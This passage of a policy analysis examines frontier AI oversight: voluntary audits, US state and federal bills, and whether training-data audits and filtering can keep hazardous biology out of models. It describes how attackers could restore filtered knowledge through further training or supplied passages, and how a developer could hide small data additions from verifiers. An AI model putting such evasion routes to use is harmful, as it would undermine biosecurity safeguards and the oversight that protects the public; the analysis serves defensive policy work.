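In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that included internal and external safety auditors. The accord is voluntary, AP notes, so a company could stop answering an auditor's questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent auditing, wants audits to be mandatory for every frontier developer.

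Groups that agree on the general idea still disagree about who should write the rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants one national standard. Its chief executive warned at a December panel that differing state rules would be especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On the same panel, the head of the privacy group EPIC said that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed some changes in the July bill but objected to its override of state laws and its lack of protection for whistleblowers (ARI, *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*).

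Even a modest state bill can fail. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House told Republican leaders it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Some Democrats want to go beyond disclosure. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed that federal standards define the necessary safeguards and that independent auditors check them before release. MeriTalk noted that she could return as committee chair if Democrats won the Senate, and they have since won it. Her plan would be closer to a safety mandate, and harder to pass while Trump is president.

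### One dangerous model

Suppose a very large developer starts a 100-day training run on 1 February. On 1 June, its tests show that the model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The developer uses the model internally over the summer and releases it, with safeguards, on 1 September. The table compares what each policy could do, assuming that rules like those in BIS's 2024 proposal and the July FRONTIER Act were fully in force:

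| Event | Hardware tracking | Weight security | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February: training starts | Officials may already know about the run | Protects the weights from the first day | Shows the developer's general safety plan |
| 1 June: the tests show danger | Shows nothing new unless reports include test results | Protects the model but does not reveal the danger | A verifier could tell officials within days |
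| 10 June: a thief starts copying the weights | May later reveal a thief who needs many chips | Could stop the theft | Officials hear within 72 hours of discovery |
| 1 September: the developer releases the model | Does not affect customers | Does not affect customers | The public can read the risk assessment |

Without a verifier, officials might not learn about the test result until the developer's next quarterly summary. If the developer had sent its last summary on 31 May, the next might not arrive until the end of August. Independent verification could therefore give health officials most of the summer to prepare, as well as a second opinion on the result.

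Only weight security could stop the theft itself. If the developer noticed the copying in time to cut the connection, its report would mainly help officials warn other companies about the same thief. If it noticed a month later, the thief would already have the model when the report arrived.

Publishing the risk assessment could help a thief choose a target, since it would show which company's model was most useful for making a virus. The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact such details if they explained why and gave officials the full version. Redaction reduces the danger but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

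Transparency rules are weakest against a developer that never declares itself. A company that secretly trained a model above 10²⁶ operations would publish no plan and hire no auditor, and the law would provide no way to find it unless an employee spoke up. A chip registry could reveal that the company held tens of thousands of chips. Neither the rules nor a registry would reliably find a small group training a biological model. The transparency laws would also exempt open-weight models below their compute threshold, such as Kimi K2.5.

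## Could audits of training data do the job?

Most of the information a model can provide comes from its training data, so a government could also try to prevent catastrophic misuse by checking that data. "Audit" can mean three different checks. Developers can publish a summary of where their data came from. Inspectors can confidentially search the data for hazardous material, such as instructions for making a virus more dangerous. And a developer can try to prove that it trained a model on the data it declared and nothing else. Inspections depend on such proof, because a developer could otherwise show inspectors a clean dataset and train on another.

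### Published summaries

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. One aim is to show what copyrighted material the data includes, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) covers who made the model, what types of data they used and how much. According to MLex's *AI providers get new EU template to disclose content used for training* (2025), the template is meant to help rights holders and people whose personal information may be in the data.

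California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, has similar aims. It requires developers of generative AI to post a general description of their datasets, including whether the datasets contain copyrighted works or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic (model-generated) data.

These summaries reveal almost nothing about dangerous content. On the EU form, developers list the websites that supplied the most text and the steps they took to remove illegal material. But a published virology paper is legal, and it may be on the same website as thousands of harmless ones. A reader could learn that a model was trained on text from a scientific publisher's website, but not whether that text included the few most dangerous papers. A more detailed summary would be dangerous in itself, because attackers could use a public list of hazardous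 documents to decide what to read.

### Searching for one document in ten million

A confidential inspection avoids that problem, but random sampling works badly when hazardous documents are very rare. If one document in ten million is hazardous, the chance that a sample of n documents includes at least one is:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ

If one document in 10 million is hazardous, auditors would have to sample about 30 million documents for a 95% chance of finding one. At one minute per document, reading them would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work, and might turn up only a single hazardous document. China's 2024 security requirements for generative AI have companies check at least 4,000 random items by hand. A sample of 4,000 can show whether a dataset contains a lot of forbidden content, but it would have only a 0.04% chance of finding a document this rare.

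Auditors therefore have to scan everything with a classifier that labels each document as hazardous or harmless. Suppose a dataset has one billion documents, of which 100 are hazardous. A classifier that catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 95 hazardous documents and about 10 million harmless ones. One person would still need more than 80 years to read them all. If the classifier wrongly flagged only one harmless document in 100,000, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, which one person could read in a month.

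A developer that only wants to remove hazardous material can tolerate far more false alarms than an auditor can. It can delete everything the classifier flags, without anyone reading the documents, and lose 1% of its data.

A classifier that scores well in the laboratory may not work on real data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at Anthropic of several ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless examples. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1 on these examples. But when the researchers used it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect that real documents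 differed too much from the artificial ones.

Inspectors also need to agree on what counts as hazardous, which is difficult because much biology is dual-use, meaning it can help both vaccine developers and attackers. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, divides the subject into three tiers of risk. Models would answer questions in the lowest tier for anyone, those in the middle tier only for verified researchers, and those in the highest tier for almost no one. Inspectors could use similar tiers to look only for the most dangerous material. Experts would still have to agree on each document's tier and keep their detailed criteria secret.

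### Does removing hazardous text work?

The best public evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens per model, using about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP for each. They trained one model on all the data. For the others, they removed biology documents that could be relevant to weapons.

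The full filter has two steps. A simple program first lets through any document with fewer than two words from a blocklist, and more than 90% of documents pass this way. A small language model then checks the rest and flags those to remove. In the last stage of training, the blocklist alone would have removed 9.36% of documents, but the second step reduced this to 4.96%.

The filter used less than 1% of the compute needed for training. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which would cost roughly $5,200 at the rental price used earlier. The cost depends mainly on the amount of data, so filtering the 17 trillion tokens in the $125 million example might cost around $160,000.

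The filtered models scored no better than chance on hazardous biology questions when shown each answer separately. They scored higher when shown the answers together, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

They then tried to restore the missing knowledge, as someone with a downloaded or stolen model might. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner.

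The chips for this attack would cost only about $60 at the price used earlier, so an attacker could easily afford to train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get. The text they used came from a research project that spent more than $200,000 on datasets and tests, and it was only a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge. A novice would also struggle to choose the right documents, though a trained biologist would struggle less.

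When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. A model that can search the internet may therefore regain some of what its developer removed. Circuit breaking, which is applied after training to disrupt a model's processing of harmful topics, helped when passages were supplied. But no defence withstood an attacker who both supplied passages and trained the model further. The researchers point out that people who can find such passages with a search tool could also read them without the model, so the model may add less. It could still help a novice understand them.

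Teaching the models false information did not work either. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately incorrect documents about biological threats to the training data, which often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions.

Anthropic's results were weaker. Filtering reduced a model's accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over chance. Its scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues do not give the model's exact size, and they did not test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge.

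### More precise filters

A long article on farming may contain two sentences about a dangerous disease. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed only the relevant tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

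On medical text, their largest token-filtered model performed like an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction. If the 7,000-fold reduction also held for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the model would know about as much in the removed field as an unfiltered one trained with 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, slightly less than O'Brien and colleagues used. That is a very long extrapolation from small models, though both methods became more effective as the models grew.

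Labelling errors made the filter less effective, but Rathi and Radford could make up for much of this by removing more text, some of it harmless. Token filtering also slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology, the field closest to medicine. A filter for dangerous virology might similarly weaken a model's knowledge of ordinary virology, which would matter to vaccine researchers.

### Models trained on biological sequences

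Filtering has been less convincing for specialised models trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of genomes, left viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes plants and animals, including humans) out of its training data. This made the model much worse at predicting how genetic changes affect such viruses.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that further training could quickly restore some of the missing knowledge. That knowledge transferred well between closely related viruses but much less well between distant ones. They also found that the model held useful information about viruses before any further training. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a similar weakness in the protein model ESM3.

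These models can't make up for it by refusing requests, because they process sequences and can't tell what a user intends. The review therefore relies mostly on outside controls, such as limits on who may use a model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), takes this approach, with checks on users that depend on each tool's risk. Such checks work only while the tool's owner controls access to it.

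### Restricting the most hazardous biological data

Governments could also keep some new data from reaching most developers in the first place. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL):

| Level | Examples of data | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Almost all biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access with usage records |
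| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. A model trained there on highly hazardous data would also have to stay inside, which combines data control with weight security.

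The proposal covers only newly created data, because no one can withdraw data that is already public. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write objective rules for all scientists, including those at private companies. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them to an independent body. Other countries with major laboratories would need similar rules, since open data crosses borders.

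The proposal assumes that a model needs data on how viruses behave, not just their genetic sequences, to learn the most dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict a virus's fitness from sequences alone. If larger models did this well for human viruses, the levels would need revision.

Restrictions could also slow the response to an outbreak. The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response* (2026) discusses how the system would have worked in the pandemic's first weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the limits on any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. This exemption answers much of the objection, but only if officials recognise an outbreak quickly, and they know least in its first days.

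Experts also disagree about how far the limits should reach. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026) proposes restricting only a narrow set of pathogen data, with regular reviews. NTI's Jaime Yassif considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogens would be enough or would have to cover more of biology. A broader rule would make it harder for an attacker to restore the knowledge filtered out of a model, but it would also delay many more harmless projects.

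### Proving which data a model saw

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to check a developer's account of its training. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer calculates a fingerprint of the whole dataset and combines it with a random number. The result determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. Changing even one character of the data would produce a completely different order.
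2. The developer saves snapshots of the weights at regular intervals.
3. After training, it gives the data, code and snapshots to a verifier, who recalculates the order.
4. The verifier tests whether each snapshot fits the data that the model is supposed to have just seen.
5. As in Shavit's scheme for checking training runs, the verifier re-runs the training between any suspicious pair of snapshots.

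The fourth step relies on memorisation. A model predicts text it has just seen slightly better than similar text it has never seen. For each piece of training data, the verifier calculates:

memorisation = average loss on unseen data − loss on this piece

Lower loss means better predictions, so this number should rise sharply in the snapshot taken just after the model trained on the piece. If it does not, the developer may have invented the snapshot or skipped the data.

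The new tests, using 1% of the data, cost about 1.3% as much as the original training, or $1.6 million for the example training run that cost $125 million. Repeating parts of the training would add to this cost. In experiments on models with up to 1 billion parameters, the method exposed several kinds of false record, including one that joined two separate training runs.

Small secret additions are much harder to detect. The memorisation test can't find them, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Repeating part of the training revealed an addition of 5% from a different source, but the researchers say a modest amount of data added in only a few places would escape detection. A hundred hazardous documents of 10,000 tokens each would make up one part in 17 million of the data in the earlier example. The method can therefore help establish that an inspector saw nearly all of a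 dataset, but it can't rule out a small hidden collection of weapons research.

It also assumes the verifier has suitable hardware and will keep the developer's secrets. Later researchers have reduced both problems, but only for small models. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, using models with up to 117 million parameters. The same year, Abbaszadeh, Pappas, Katz and Papadopoulos showed how a developer could prove it had trained a model correctly without revealing its data or weights. Producing the proof took about 15 minutes for each training step of a model with 10 million parameters, so the method is far from practical for a model 100,000 times larger.

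### Abilities that come from elsewhere

A developer can train one model on text generated by another. If the model that generated the text has learned dangerous biology, its answers may pass that knowledge on in fragments that each look harmless. An inspector would have to scan the synthetic text, identify the model that generated it, and find out what that model had learned.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem, because the model creates much of its own training data by attempting tasks. Choi and colleagues' method does not cover it, since the developer can't commit to data that does not exist yet. An inspector could instead examine the tasks and the program that scores the attempts. Tasks that rewarded breaking into computer networks would be an obvious warning, but a model might learn much the same skills from ordinary programming tasks.

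Models can also work things out from very little evidence. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from the occasional French phrases in its English training documents. A model that reasons well might similarly combine ordinary facts about biology to reach a dangerous conclusion that no document states. Inspectors would therefore still have to test the finished model.

Filtering seems best suited to precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why it worked for hazardous biology when other researchers had less success filtering toxic language. Filtering looks much less promising for cyberattacks. Finding software flaws draws on the same skills as writing and repairing software, so removing all the relevant text would ruin the model for programmers.

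### Secrets in the data

Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, says in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies hide the details of their training data to protect their competitive position and avoid copyright claims. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the data for its open-weight model. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the major developers that mentioned such filtering had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. A confidential audit could answer those questions.

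Companies will be reluctant to cooperate. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage training data, predicts that commercial concerns will make developers hesitate to reveal their training records and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. An inspector who worked only there would have no copy of the records or weights to lose, but a developer being sued over copyright might still fear what the inspector could be ordered to reveal.

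The documents that a filter removes also need protection, because together they contain the hazardous text an attacker would need to restore a filtered model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents their filter removed. An audit would create a similar collection every time it flagged dangerous documents, so the auditor should delete that collection or store it as securely as the model's weights.

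### Filtering compared with weight security

Filtering can make a model less dangerous even after someone steals it or its developer publishes it. Weight security can't do this, but it protects every ability a model has, including those that no filter could remove:

| Situation | Weight security | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses a hosted model | No direct effect | The model lacks much of the removed knowledge |
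| A thief tries to copy the weights | May stop the theft | No effect on the theft |
| An attacker has the weights, stolen or published | No further effect | The attacker has to restore or supply the knowledge |
| An attacker already has the hazardous documents | May still keep the model away | Little effect |
| An attacker wants help with a cyberattack | May keep the model away | Probably little effect |

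Filtering is therefore most valuable for open-weight models. The gap between open and closed models gives defenders only months, but a successful filter could keep some biological knowledge out of a published model until attackers obtained the data to restore it. Filtering doesn't affect models that people can already download.

Filtering also has to happen before training. If a developer discovered dangerous knowledge in a finished model, reliably removing it could mean repeating the $125 million run, whereas the developer could strengthen its protection of the weights at any time. An audit to enforce filtering would therefore need to begin when the developer first planned the run.

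Legitimate biologists would lose access to the removed knowledge too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a hosted model could give trusted users a separate database of hazardous information, since a filtered model can still use documents in its prompt. The developer would then have to guard the database instead of a model. If it also trained an unfiltered model for these users, it would still have to protect those weights from theft.
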